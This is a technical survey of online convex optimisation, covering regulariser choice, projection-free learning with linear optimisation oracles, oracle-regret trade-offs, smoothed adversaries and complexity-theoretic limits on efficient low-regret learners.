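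An algorithm that makes too few queries can't distinguish either set from the unit ball, so it must choose its regulariser without knowing anything about $s$. Suppose it chooses $\frac12x^\top Hx$. Curvature 1 requires $s^\top H^{-1}s\le1$, which can hold for most directions of $s$ only if the eigenvalues of $H$ average at least a constant times $\rho^2$. The regulariser then reaches values of order $\rho^2$ at typical unit vectors, nearly all of which lie in $X$. Averaging the curvature over directions at every point extends the argument to regularisers that aren't quadratic. The best regret bound that FTRL's standard analysis can give is therefore of order $\rho\sqrt T$. With $\rho=10$, the plain quadratic gives a bound of $10\sqrt T$ instead of $1.4\sqrt T$.

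An algorithm that can access the sets only through oracles needs exponentially many queries to find a regulariser with near-optimal range and curvature before the game starts. The game itself need not be hard to play, because the adversary has to reveal the spike to use it. The learner can start with the plain quadratic $\frac12|x|^2$ and, when a loss $\hat\ell$ longer than 2 appears, restart with the regulariser $\frac12|x|^2+\frac12\langle x,\hat\ell\rangle^2$. Whenever a later loss is more than twice as long as the current $\hat\ell$, the learner restarts with that loss as the new $\hat\ell$. This happens at most about $\log_2\rho$ times, and between restarts every loss has bounded size in the relevant norm. The total regret is of order $\sqrt{T\log d}$, which is within a factor of $\sqrt{\log d}$ of the best possible.

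For this family of games, a learner who adapts to the losses does nearly as well as one who knew the best regulariser from the start. It remains open whether an efficient learner can do this for all symmetric sets, and neither lower bound rules it out.

### Sets for which the check is easy

For many explicit families, polynomial-time algorithms can maximise a quadratic to within a constant factor. Bhattiprolu and colleagues relate the existence of such algorithms to the *type-2 constant* of a norm. This is the smallest $K$ such that, for every finite sequence of vectors $x_i$, the expected squared norm of $\sum_i\pm x_i$, with signs chosen by fair coin tosses, is at most $K^2\sum_i\|x_i\|^2$. It is the counterpart of martingale type for steps $x_i$ fixed in advance.

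A small type-2 constant isn't enough on its own, because the spiked ball has one. But it is enough for norms that don't change when coordinates are permuted or their signs are flipped, such as the $\ell_p$ norms with $2 \le p < \infty$. If quadratic maximisation is tractable for two sets with bounded type-2 constants, it is also tractable for their sums, intersections, subspaces and quotients.

Under two complexity assumptions, Bhattiprolu and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the maximum for every matrix when the type-2 constant grows as a power of the dimension. The maximum can still be easy to compute for regularisers, which only involve positive definite matrices. For example, the $\ell_1$ ball has a type-2 constant of order $\sqrt d$, but a convex quadratic reaches its maximum over the ball at a corner, so the maximum is the largest diagonal entry of $H^{-1}$.

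An easy check doesn't make the whole algorithm fast, since the program still has exponentially many grid points. An easy check does help if one searches only among quadratic regularisers $\frac12x^\top Hx$, which have $d(d+1)/2$ unknowns. The range on $X$ is half the maximum of $x^\top Hx$, the curvature constraint involves the maximum over $L$ described above, and both give convex conditions on $H$. If one can approximately maximise quadratics over $X$ and $L$, a cutting-plane method finds a nearly best quadratic regulariser in polynomial time.

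The best quadratic may still be far from the best regulariser. When actions lie in the $\ell_1$ ball and losses in the cube, the best $H$ is a multiple of the identity, by symmetry. The regret bound is then $\sqrt{dT}$, while an entropy gives a bound of order $\sqrt{T\ln d}$.

### The symmetry requirement

The theorem covers only sets that are symmetric about the origin, but a short argument removes this restriction for the action set. Subtracting a fixed vector from every action changes the learner's loss and the benchmark equally, so we can assume that $X$ contains the origin. Let $X'$ be the convex hull of $X$ and its mirror image $-X$. The most that an action in $X'$ can gain from a total loss vector $v$ is the larger of $h(v)$ and $h(-v)$, where $h$ is the gain function of $X$. Both are non-negative because $X$ contains the origin, so their maximum is at most their sum. If the loss set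 is symmetric, negating every step of the adversary's random walk gives another allowed walk. The largest expected gain for $X'$ is therefore at most twice that for $X$, and by the two-sided bound on the value, the best possible regret for $X'$ is at most four times that for $X$.

The learner can compute a regulariser for $X'$ and use it on $X$, where its range is no larger and its curvature is the same. This covers the experts problem. Subtracting ½ from every loss, as in the worked example, makes the loss set symmetric, and subtracting the uniform distribution from every action moves the simplex so that it contains the origin. (One then works in the space of vectors whose entries sum to zero.)

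The same trick fails for loss sets. Suppose actions lie between $-1$ and 1 and losses lie between 1 and 2. Always playing $-1$ then gives zero regret, but making the loss set symmetric extends it to $[-2, 2]$, where the rate is positive. A regulariser designed for the larger set may therefore be far from optimal for the original one, and a general method would have to use the fact that some losses can't occur.

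### Later work

There still seems to be no polynomial-time algorithm that finds a near-optimal regulariser for general symmetric sets. Recent papers instead give more explicit regularisers to choose from.

*Block-Norm Geometries for Online Mirror Descent with Sparse Losses* (2026) considers losses with few nonzero entries. A block norm divides the coordinates into groups and adds up the Euclidean lengths of the groups. One large group gives the Euclidean norm, and $d$ groups of one coordinate give the $\ell_1$ norm, so block norms cover the range between gradient descent and entropy-like methods. The paper constructs a single instance whose action set is the convex hull of the simplex and one extra point. Up to logarithmic factors, both standard choices have regret of order at least $d^{1/4}\sqrt T$ on this instance, while a suitable block norm achieves order $\sqrt T$. In 10,000 dimensions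 the difference is a factor of about 10, so considering only the two textbook regularisers can lead to much higher regret even for a simple set.

*Polynomial-Time Near-Optimal Estimation over Certain Type-2 Convex Bodies* (2025) studies a related problem in statistics, estimating an unknown quantity that lies in a known convex set. It builds on the algorithms of Bhattiprolu and colleagues and assumes an oracle that approximately maximises quadratics over the set. The running time of those algorithms depends on $R/r$ only through its logarithm, whereas the regulariser program needs a grid whose size grows as a power of $R/r$. A similar approach to regret would need a way to describe near-optimal regularisers with polynomially many parameters, and nobody has found one for general sets.

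## How much regret does it cost to reach the action set only through an optimisation oracle?

A learner who already has a good regulariser must still minimise it, plus the past losses, over the action set in every round. For the plain quadratic this step is a projection. Write $S_t$ for the sum of the first $t$ loss vectors and $x_1$ for the first action. FTRL then plays

$$y_{t+1}=\arg\min_{x\in X}F_t(x),\qquad F_t(x)=\eta\langle S_t,x\rangle+\tfrac12|x-x_1|^2,$$

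which is the point of $X$ nearest to $x_1-\eta S_t$. If $X$ has diameter $D$ and the losses have length at most $G$, the regret is at most $GD\sqrt T$ in any dimension. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor for all such sets. (In this section $D$ is a diameter, and the comparison is with this general guarantee, which may be well above the rate of a particular instance.)

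For many sets, projection is slow but minimising a linear function is fast. In the routing problem, minimising a linear function is a shortest-path computation, while projection is a quadratic optimisation over all flows. *Playing Non-linear Games with Linear Oracles* (Garber and Hazan, 2013) gives further examples, including rotations and the convex hulls that arise in matching problems. On the set of matrices whose singular values add up to at most 1, a linear function reaches its minimum at a matrix built from one pair of singular vectors, while projection needs all of them. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, computing all the pairs takes on the order of $10^9$ operations, while finding the leading pair takes repeated multiplications by the matrix, at about $10^6$ operations each.

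Mhammedi (2022), in *Exploiting the Curvature of Feasible Sets for Faster Projection-Free Online Learning*, shows that a linear optimisation oracle can simulate one projection with on the order of $d^2$ calls and $d^4$ further operations, up to logarithmic factors. Both counts are polynomial, so regret of order $GD\sqrt T$ is efficiently achievable in the sense defined at the start. But for $d=10{,}000$ this means about $10^8$ calls per round. The practical problem is how low regret can be with only a few calls per round.

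### Online Frank-Wolfe

Hazan and Kale showed in 2012 that one call per round is enough for regret of order $T^{3/4}$. Their method, online Frank-Wolfe, adapts an optimisation algorithm from 1956. Weibel, Koolen and colleagues (2026), in *An $\Omega(T^{3/4})$ lower bound for projection-free online learning*, use this version:

1. Play $x_t$, observe $\ell_t$ and add it to the running total $S_t$.
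2. Compute $q=\eta S_t+x_t-x_1$, the gradient of $F_t$ at $x_t$.
3. Ask the oracle for a point $v$ of $X$ that minimises $\langle q,v\rangle$.
4. Move a fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards it: $x_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)x_t+\gamma v$.

The new action is an average of two points of $X$, so it needs no projection. It follows the FTRL action $y=y_{t+1}$ at some distance. Since $v$ minimises the linear function and $y$ minimises $F_t$, the vectors $x_t-y$ and $v-y$ have an inner product of at most zero. Expanding the square then gives

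$$|x_{t+1}-y|^2\;\le\;(1-2\gamma)\,|x_t-y|^2+\gamma^2D^2 .$$

The first term shrinks the gap. The second arises because $v$ may be a distant corner of $X$, so a step toward it can move the learner away from $y$ even when $x_t$ already equals $y$. Over many rounds, this term alone allows a gap of about $D\sqrt{\gamma/2}$. The FTRL action also moves by up to $\eta G$ per round, which adds about $\eta G/\gamma$ to the gap.

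Each unit of distance can add as much as $G$ to the regret in each round. With $\gamma$ of order $T^{-1/2}$ and $\eta$ of order $(D/G)T^{-3/4}$, both gaps are of order $DT^{-1/4}$, so they add regret of order $GD\,T^{3/4}$ in total. The bias from the regulariser, $D^2/(2\eta)$, has the same order. The best proved constant multiplying $GD\,T^{3/4}$ in the regret bound is about 1.755. For $G=D=1$ and a million rounds, projection guarantees regret of at most 1,000, whereas $T^{3/4}$ is about 31,600 and the bound with the constant is about 55,500.

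Hazan and Minasyan (2020), in *Faster Projection-free Online Learning*, remarked that this bound had not changed for a decade. *Optimized projection-free algorithms for online learning* (2025) searched for better settings by computing worst-case regret numerically, with one, two and three calls per round. Without the term $x_t-x_1$ in the query, regret seemed to grow faster, roughly like $T^{7/8}$. The experiments led to the conjecture that no fixed choice of coefficients improves on $T^{3/4}$ with a constant number of calls.

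### Problems where a few calls are enough

Randomness helps when losses are linear. Follow-the-perturbed-leader adds random noise to $S_t$ and plays the oracle's answer. Weibel and colleagues give its regret as order $d^{1/4}\sqrt T$, with one call per round. With 100 dimensions and a million rounds, this is about 3,200 before constants. The method plays a random corner of the set, whose average loss equals the loss of the average point only when losses are linear. For smooth convex losses, Hazan and Minasyan adapted the method to reach regret of order $T^{2/3}$ with one call per round.

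Garber and Hazan obtained regret of order $\sqrt T$ for arbitrary convex losses when $X$ is a polytope. Their algorithm stores the current action as a weighted average of corners. It avoids the long steps that slow down Frank-Wolfe by moving only a limited amount of weight to the new corner after each oracle call, taken from the corners that score worst on the linear function. The resulting point is at least as good for the linear function as every point of $X$ within a chosen distance $r$ of the current action, and it lies within $\sqrt d\,\mu r$ of that action. The error term in the inequality above then shrinks along with the gap.

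The regret is of order $GD\mu\sqrt{dT}$, where $\mu$ is roughly the ratio of the polytope's diameter to the smallest distance between a corner and a face that doesn't contain it. For the simplex $\mu=\sqrt2$, and for the usual polytopes of combinatorial optimisation $\mu$ is polynomial in $d$.

Curved sets allow fast learning for a different reason. A set is $\lambda$-strongly convex if, for any two of its points at distance $c$, it contains a ball of radius $\lambda c^2/8$ around their midpoint. The unit disc has $\lambda=1$. A polytope isn't strongly convex for any $\lambda>0$ because its faces are flat. On a strongly convex set, the oracle's answers to queries $p$ and $q$ differ by at most $2|p-q|/(\lambda(|p|+|q|))$.

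Mhammedi uses this to make the naive strategy of playing the best action so far work. If $|S_t|$ is at least of order $\sqrt t$, the best action barely moves between rounds, and the total regret is of order $\sqrt T$. If $|S_t|$ is smaller, no fixed action has gained much, so the learner only needs to do about as well as the origin. Mhammedi's algorithm multiplies the best action by a learned scale, which keeps its regret against the origin bounded. It doesn't know in advance when $|S_t|$ will be small for the last time, so it runs two copies, restarts one of them whenever $|S_t|$ is small, and weights them with a form of Hedge. This takes two oracle calls per round and gives regret of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithms.

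For general sets, Mhammedi replaces $X$ with a slightly smaller, rounder set. If $\varepsilon$ is the amount of rounding, shrinking the set adds regret of order $\varepsilon T$, and the new set's weak curvature adds regret of order $\sqrt{T/\varepsilon}$. Choosing $\varepsilon=T^{-1/3}$ balances the two terms and gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$, times a factor that depends on how elongated the set is. Each linear optimisation over the rounded set takes about $d$ calls to the original oracle.

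### What a limited number of calls costs in high dimension

Sinha (2026), in *Online Frank-Wolfe Cannot Beat $T^{3/4}$*, proved the conjecture and extended it to all deterministic learners. A learner who makes at most $b$ calls between decisions has regret of at least

$$2^{-1/4}\,GD\,b^{-1/4}\,T^{3/4}$$

on some action set in dimension $2b(T-1)+1$. With one call per round and a million rounds, this is about 26,600. The best upper bound is 55,500, so online Frank-Wolfe is within a factor of about 2.1 of the best deterministic algorithm.

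The proof requires the learner to play only actions that it knows are allowed. The set could be just the convex hull of the points seen so far, so the learner must stay in that hull. The adversary arranges the corners of the set in a sequence $w_1,w_2,\dots,w_{M+1}$, where $M=b(T-1)+1$. Each corner after the first combines a position on a path shared by all corners with a component of length $D/2$ along its own coordinate. The steps of the path are at right angles to each other, and each has squared length $D^2/(2M)$.

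Each $w_i$ has the same inner product with every later corner. A query that combines past losses and past answers therefore gives all sufficiently late corners the same score, and the oracle breaks the tie in favour of the earliest, so each call reveals at most one new corner. In each round the adversary picks a loss that is zero on every corner the learner could have reached and $-c$ on all later ones. The learner's loss is always zero, so its regret against the last corner grows by $c$ per round.

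The gain $c$ can be as large as $G$ times the distance between the reachable corners and the later ones. If the learner averages the $k$ most recent corners, their private coordinates partly cancel, leaving a length of order $D/\sqrt k$, but the average lags behind on the path by order $D\sqrt{k/M}$. The best choice, $k\approx\sqrt M$, leaves a distance of order $DM^{-1/4}$. Over $T$ rounds this gives $T\cdot T^{-1/4}=T^{3/4}$ when $b$ is constant.

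A deterministic learner could also query in directions unrelated to anything it has seen. The adversary can simulate such a learner beforehand and make the unseen part of the path orthogonal to every new direction, which requires one extra dimension per call.

A learner can get around a path whose position is known by randomising its queries. On a similar fixed instance with 256 rounds, Weibel and colleagues found that follow-the-perturbed-leader had regret 10.9, compared with 64.1 for every method that only combines past losses and answers. To cover randomised learners, they hide the path by a random rotation in a much larger space and add a small ball to the set, so that unrelated queries return uninformative points. Every learner with $m$ calls per round then has expected regret of at least $0.2\,GD\,T^{3/4}m^{-1/4}$, up to rounding, even though the losses are linear. For a million rounds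 and one call per round, the proof needs more than $10^{27}$ dimensions. They did not try to optimise this number, but the dimension has to be at least of order $T$, because below that follow-the-perturbed-leader does better.

### The exact trade-off between calls and regret

Aggarwal (2026), in *Sharp Oracle–Regret Tradeoffs for Projection-Free Online Convex Optimization*, determined the best regret for any budget of calls. If the learner may make $Q$ calls in total and at most $B$ in any round, the best dimension-free guarantee is, up to a constant factor,

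$$GD\,\max\Big\{\sqrt T,\ \frac{T}{(1+\min\{Q,BT\})^{1/4}}\Big\}.$$

| Calls per round | Calls in a million rounds | Order of regret ($G=D=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in every 100 rounds | $10^4$ | 100,000 |
| 1 | $10^6$ | 31,600 |
| 16 | $1.6\times10^7$ | 15,800 |
| 10,000 | $10^{10}$ | 3,160 |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{12}$ | 1,000 |

Halving the regret takes 16 times as many calls, and recovering order $\sqrt T$ takes about $T^2$ calls in total.

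To achieve the upper bound, the learner divides the game into $M$ blocks, repeats one action throughout each block, and then uses $H$ oracle calls to compute an approximate projection. Its regret is about $GD(T/\sqrt M+T/\sqrt H)$, so with $Q=MH$ calls in total, the best choice is $M=H=\sqrt Q$. With a million calls over a million rounds, the learner would compute 1,000 projections using 1,000 calls each. To stay within a limit on calls per round, the learner alternates between two copies of the algorithm and spreads each copy's projection over the block in which the other copy plays.

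The lower bound uses a game with $m$ phases whose action set is the product of a cube and a simplex. In each phase, the loss decreases along a new random direction in the cube and increases with the length of the simplex part. Corners found in earlier phases are unlikely to point in the new direction. Corners found in the current phase can point that way, but each has its whole simplex part on one coordinate, so an average of $N$ of them has a simplex part of length at least of order $1/\sqrt N$. To avoid regret of order $1/\sqrt m$ per round, an algorithm therefore needs on the order of $m$ new corners in every phase, or $m^2$ oracle calls in total. Setting $m\approx\sqrt Q$ gives the formula.

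The proved constants in Aggarwal's theorem are 1/100 and 6. For a million rounds with one oracle call per round, the lower bound is only 316, too small to show a gap from projection. Sinha's bound does show a gap at that length for deterministic learners. Aggarwal's losses include a Euclidean norm, so they aren't linear. That is why the result can hold in a dimension of order $\sqrt T\log T$, where follow-the-perturbed-leader would beat $T^{3/4}$ on linear losses.

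### Why the faster algorithms don't contradict these bounds

In each lower bound, the adversary chooses the set after the number of rounds is fixed, and the set's dimension grows with $T$. The upper bound for polytopes, of order $GD\mu\sqrt{dT}$, also grows with the dimension $d$. Sinha's action set is a simplex, which is a polytope, and with one call per round it has $T+1$ corners, so $d = T$. The upper bound is then at least of order $GDT$, so it gives no useful guarantee, because no learner's regret can exceed $GDT$.

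For a fixed polytope and a long enough game, the algorithm of Garber and Hazan has the smaller regret bound. On the simplex, ignoring constants, its bound of $GD\sqrt{2dT}$ is smaller than $GD\,T^{3/4}$ if $d$ is below $\sqrt T/2$, which is 500 for a million rounds. One oracle call per round can therefore give regret of order $\sqrt T$ on every fixed polytope, and the extra regret from using only the oracle appears in the factor that depends on the polytope's dimension and shape.

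By the same comparison, Mhammedi's $T^{2/3}$ bound for general sets improves on ordinary Frank-Wolfe steps only in low dimensions. Weibel and colleagues prove that, with $d$ calls per round in dimension $d$, those steps already give regret of order $T^{3/4}d^{-1/4}$. This is no larger than $T^{2/3}$ once $d$ reaches $T^{1/3}$, which is 100 for a million rounds.

### Huge classes without linear structure

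In the routing problem, the learner can handle a billion routes because their losses are linear in 60 numbers, so it only has to add noise to those 60. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) studies $N$ experts whose losses need not be related. One oracle returns the loss of a given expert under a given action of the adversary. Another returns, in a single step, the best expert against any mixture of the adversary's actions.

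Even with an optimisation oracle, no algorithm, randomised or not, can guarantee an average regret below ½ in total time much less than $\sqrt N$. Hazan and Koren also give an algorithm that matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors. It takes nearly constant time per round and has average regret of order $N^{1/4}/\sqrt T$, so it reaches average regret $\varepsilon$ in total time of order $\sqrt N/\varepsilon^2$. Hedge needs far fewer rounds, about $(\ln N)/\varepsilon^2$, but has to update $N$ weights in each round.

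Suppose each expert is one setting of 60 switches, so that $N=2^{60}\approx10^{18}$. Ignoring the dependence on $\varepsilon$, the oracle reduces the time from about $10^{18}$ steps to about $10^9$. With 200 switches, the learner still needs about $10^{30}$ steps. If the data were independent draws from a fixed distribution, the learner could collect a number of examples proportional to $\ln N$ (about 42 for 60 switches) and call the oracle once. An optimisation oracle is therefore exponentially less useful against an adversary than on independent data.

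The hardness carries over to continuous problems. For losses that change at a bounded rate (Lipschitz losses) but are not convex, reaching low average regret takes time exponential in the dimension, even if the learner can solve the corresponding offline problem in one step.

### Smoothed adversaries

One way around this result is to weaken the adversary. In smoothed online learning, the learner labels an instance in each round and is compared with the best predictor in a class. The adversary draws each instance from a distribution it chooses, whose density can be at most $1/\sigma$ times that of a fixed base distribution. At $\sigma=1$ the instances are independent draws from the base distribution, and as $\sigma$ falls towards 0 the adversary becomes unrestricted.

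Let $d$ now be the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of instances that its predictors can label in every possible way. Without limits on computing time, the best regret is of order $\sqrt{dT\ln(1/\sigma)}$, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm in *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Han and colleagues, 2022) achieves regret of order $\sqrt{dT/\sqrt\sigma}$ with one call per round to an oracle that finds the best predictor for a given data set. Before each call, the learner adds invented instances, drawn from the base distribution and labelled at random. These can stand in for future instances because the adversary's $T$ instances look like a subset of roughly $T/\sigma$ draws from the base distribution.

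$1/\sqrt\sigma$ is exponentially larger than $\ln(1/\sigma)$. For $d=10$, $\sigma=10^{-12}$ and a target average regret of 0.1, the bound with $\ln(1/\sigma)$ requires about 28,000 rounds and the bound with $1/\sqrt\sigma$ about a billion, ignoring constants and other logarithms.

Some such gap is unavoidable. On a domain of $1/\sigma$ instances with a uniform base distribution, every adversary satisfies the density condition, so the hardness results for unrestricted adversaries apply. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that any algorithm with running time well below $\sqrt{d/\sigma}$ has regret of at least order $\sqrt{T\sqrt{d/\sigma}}$. Block, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning*, independently show that a learner needs total time of order at least $1/\sqrt\sigma$ if it must commit to a predictor from the class before seeing each instance.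 They leave open what the best oracle-based algorithm is without this restriction.

These algorithms sample from the base distribution, which a learner may not know. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. In each round, its learner adds fresh Gaussian noise to the past instances and calls the oracle once. The learner doesn't need to know the base distribution, $\sigma$ or $T$, and its regret is of order $d\sqrt{T/\sigma}$, up to logarithms. Without knowledge of the base distribution, even a learner with unlimited computing time can't guarantee regret below order $\sqrt{dT/\sigma}$, so relying on the oracle increases regret by at most a factor of about $\sqrt d$. The exponential gap disappears in this setting because the best possible regret is much higher than when the base distribution is known.

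## What do complexity assumptions rule out?

The lower bounds in the last two sections count calls to an oracle. For algorithms that can read a complete description of the problem, the known results are conditional, meaning that a fast learner with low regret would give a fast algorithm for some problem that most researchers believe has none, such as an NP-hard one.

In these results, an efficient learner takes polynomial time per round and has regret of at most $p(d)\,T^c$, where $p$ is a polynomial and $c$ is a constant below 1. The regret condition excludes bounds that grow more slowly than $T$ but are still too large to be useful, such as $2^d\sqrt T$. At $d=50$, that bound guarantees an average regret of 0.1 only after about $10^{32}$ rounds.

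### Turning a learner into an offline solver

*Bandits with Single-Peaked Preferences and Limited Resources* (Ben-Porat, Keinan and Torkan, 2026) studies a platform that commissions content. In each round, the platform pays some of $K$ creators, within a fixed budget, and assigns each of $U$ users to one of the paid creators. A user's satisfaction with a creator is a random number between 0 and 1 with a fixed mean, and the benchmark is the best fixed assignment.

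Finding that assignment is hard even for a platform that knows all the means, because maximum coverage is a special case of the task. In maximum coverage, we choose a given number of subsets that together contain as many elements as possible. If each element is a user and each subset is a creator who satisfies exactly the users in it, total satisfaction is the number of covered elements. It is NP-hard to guarantee more than a fraction $1-1/e$, about 63 per cent, of the best coverage.

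Suppose that some fast learner had an average regret of at most 0.1 after polynomially many rounds. Give it a hard coverage problem, with the same satisfactions in every round. Its average value is within 0.1 of the optimum, so in at least one round its assignment is that good. The optimum is at least 1, so the best assignment it played achieves at least 90 per cent of it, which is NP-hard. Ben-Porat and colleagues conclude that every polynomial-time learner has regret proportional to $T$, unless P equals NP. (A learner that tosses coins would give a randomised algorithm for NP-hard problems, which most researchers consider just as unlikely.)

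This argument works only if the learner's actions are solutions of the offline problem, since otherwise a good round gives no solution to output. It doesn't always require hardness of approximation. Coverage is a whole number, so a learner with average regret below 1 would find the exact optimum. But hardness of approximation rules out even an average regret of 0.3 times the optimum.

Without time limits, a learner can achieve regret of order $U\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ by solving an NP-hard matching problem in every round. With 100 creators and a million rounds, that is about 0.04 per user per round, before constants. Ben-Porat and colleagues make the problem tractable by assuming that the creators can be ordered so that each user's satisfaction rises to a peak and then falls. Dynamic programming then finds the best assignment quickly, and an efficient learner has regret of order $UKT^{2/3}$ up to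 logarithms, or $U\sqrt{KT}$ if it knows this order and each user's peak. The assumption doesn't reduce the amount of data needed, because when the peaks are unknown, even a learner without time limits has regret of order at least $U\sqrt{KT}$.

### Which offline problem matters

A problem that is hard to solve offline is not always hard to learn online. Bampis, Christou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Online learning for min-max discrete problems* that a learner could do well by playing different solutions at different times without ever finding the best fixed one. A learner may also play outside the original set, as the log-determinant method does when it competes with the best sign matrix.

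The opposite can also happen, as in a game that Bampis and colleagues base on vertex covers. A vertex cover of a network is a set of nodes that touches every link. In each round, the nodes have weights, and the learner's loss is the largest weight in its cover. If the weights are known, the best cover is easy to find. An algorithm can try each possible threshold, discard all heavier nodes, and check whether the rest still touch every link.

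Suppose the adversary gives weight 1 to one random node in each round and weight 0 to the rest. With 1,000 nodes, a learner that picks a cover of 500 loses 0.5 per round on average, and one that picks a cover of 900 loses 0.9. A learner with low regret must therefore find small covers, which is NP-hard. Bampis and colleagues prove that no efficient learner can achieve low regret in this game unless NP equals RP, the class of problems that fast randomised algorithms solve with errors in one direction only.

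The relevant offline problem is therefore the hindsight problem of choosing one action for the whole sequence of losses. With linear losses, this is equivalent to minimising a single loss, because a sum of linear losses is also linear. But a sum of maxima can be much harder to minimise than a single maximum.

### Hardness for learners who may predict anything

Foster, Kale and Karloff (2016), in *Online Sparse Linear Regression*, prove hardness for learners that never have to output a solution. They give the example of a doctor who can order only a few of many possible tests to make a diagnosis. In each round the learner picks $k$ of $d$ features, sees their values, predicts a number and incurs the squared error as its loss. The benchmark is the best linear formula that uses the same $k$ features throughout and has a coefficient vector of length at most 1. Finding this formula is NP-hard,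 but the learner may change features every round and predict by any rule.

The proof starts from $d$ sets over $m$ elements. For any constant $D$, it is NP-hard to distinguish the case where some $k$ of the sets cover every element exactly once from the case where every choice of $k'=D\ln(d)\,k$ sets misses an element. In each round, the adversary draws a random element and a random sign $\sigma=\pm1$. Feature $j$ is $\sigma/\sqrt d$ if set $j$ contains the element and 0 otherwise. The correct answer is $\sigma/\sqrt{dk}$.

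- If $k$ sets cover everything exactly once, the sum of their features divided by $\sqrt k$ is always the correct answer. The benchmark's loss is zero, so the learner's total loss is just its regret.
- If not, the learner's chosen features miss some element. With probability at least $1/m$ the adversary draws a missed element, and the learner sees only zeros. The sign is then a coin toss to the learner, whose expected squared error is at least $1/(dk)$.

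In the second case, the learner loses at least $1/(mdk)$ per round on average, whatever prediction rule it uses. We could therefore determine which case holds from an efficient learner's total loss after polynomially many rounds. The result applies even if the learner may inspect $D\ln d$ times as many features as the benchmark uses.

Without time limits, low regret is possible if the learner sees at least two extra features per round. Foster and colleagues run Hedge over all sets of $k$ features, with a separate gradient descent for each set. For $d=100$ and $k=5$, that is about 75 million sets. Fast algorithms are known only under extra conditions on the features. *A Polynomial-time Algorithm for Online Sparse Linear Regression with Improved Regret Bound* (2025) weakens those conditions. *New Lower Bound and Upper Bounds on the Regret* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved the first lower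 bound for learners with unlimited computation. Before that, it was unclear how much of the regret came from the problem itself.

Cryptography gives another example. An adversary presents examples one at a time, and a rule from a known class labels them. Only the rule is hidden from the learner. In *A Computational Separation between Private Learning and Online Learning* (2020), Bun proved that for one such class, no efficient learner has low regret if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. According to *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024), Blum had shown in 1994 that no efficient learner can keep its total number of mistakes on this class polynomial.

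### Competing with a multiple of the optimum

When the offline problem is hard, researchers usually weaken the benchmark. If an approximation algorithm always finds a solution whose loss is at most $\alpha$ times the minimum, they measure *$\alpha$-regret*, which is the learner's total loss minus $\alpha$ times the total loss of the best fixed action. For payoffs, $\alpha$ is below 1 and the subtraction is reversed. *Efficient Online Linear Optimization with Approximation Algorithms* (Garber, 2017) lists known factors of 1.5 for the travelling salesman problem with metric distances, 2 for vertex cover with additive costs, and 0.878 for maximum cut.

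Low 1.5-regret is a much weaker guarantee than low ordinary regret. If the best fixed tour has a loss of 1 per round, a learner with low 1.5-regret may have a loss of 1.5 per round forever, and its ordinary regret after $T$ rounds is then $0.5T$.

Even this guarantee requires a new algorithm, because standard methods need nearly exact optimisation. Kakade, Kalai and Ligett found the first general method for linear losses. It works as follows when the actions and losses have no negative entries:

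1. Scale the action set $X$ up by $\alpha$. A point that costs at most $\alpha$ times the minimum over $X$ is at least as good as every point of the scaled set.
2. Run gradient descent against the scaled set. Instead of projecting exactly, use the approximation algorithm to find a point that is at least as close as the current point to everything in the scaled set.
3. Along with that point, compute a random mixture of real actions that loses no more than the point does, up to a small error, under every possible loss vector. Play the mixture.

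The mixture's regret against the scaled set is exactly the $\alpha$-regret. The method is slow because the second and third steps can take on the order of $T$ calls to the approximation algorithm in every round. Garber reduced the number of calls by combining two cutting-plane methods. *Online Improper Learning with an Approximation Oracle* (Hazan, Hu and colleagues, 2018) then achieved $\sqrt T$ regret with logarithmically many calls per round. One of its algorithms runs exponential weights over a region that contains the scaled set. It checks whether some mixture of real actions does at least as well as the region's weighted mean. If not, it cuts away part of the region and tries again.

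| Method | Order of $\alpha$-regret | Calls per round | Calls per round for $T=10^6$, before constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kakade, Kalai and Ligett | $\sqrt T$ | $T$ | 1,000,000 |
| Garber | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T\ln T$ | 13,800 |
| Garber | $T^{2/3}$ | $\ln T$ | 14 |
| Hazan and colleagues | $\sqrt T$ | $\ln T$ | 14 |

For the commissioning platform, Ben-Porat and colleagues achieve ½-regret of order $T^{2/3}$ in polynomial time, while the hardness result excludes only factors above 0.63. Bampis and colleagues use gradient descent to achieve a factor of 2 for the game based on the largest weight in a vertex cover. They prove that no efficient learner achieves a smaller constant factor unless fast randomised algorithms can solve the unique games problem, which many researchers conjecture to be NP-hard.

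### A larger constant in front of $\sqrt T$

In a milder form of hardness, a fast learner reaches regret of order $\sqrt T$ but with a larger factor than necessary. *Label optimal regret bounds for online local learning* (Awasthi, Charikar and colleagues, 2015) proves this for a game with linear payoffs. There are $n$ items and $L$ possible labels. In each round the learner sees two items and labels each, and the adversary then reveals a payoff between $-1$ and 1 for every pair of labels. The benchmark is the best fixed labelling of all the items.

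Hedge over all $L^n$ labellings has regret of order $\sqrt{nT\ln L}$, while a polynomial-time algorithm with a log-determinant regulariser has regret of order $\sqrt{nLT}$. For 100 items and 100 labels, these bounds are $21\sqrt T$ and $100\sqrt T$, ignoring constants, but Hedge must store $10^{200}$ weights. With two labels the bounds have the same order, which is why the log-determinant method lost only a constant factor to Hedge on sign matrices.

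Awasthi and colleagues also show that no fast algorithm can do polynomially better in $L$ if the planted-clique conjecture is true. The conjecture concerns a random network in which each pair of nodes is linked with probability 1/2, and someone may then have picked $q$ nodes and linked them all to each other. The conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably detect whether this happened when $q$ is polynomially smaller than the square root of the number of nodes.

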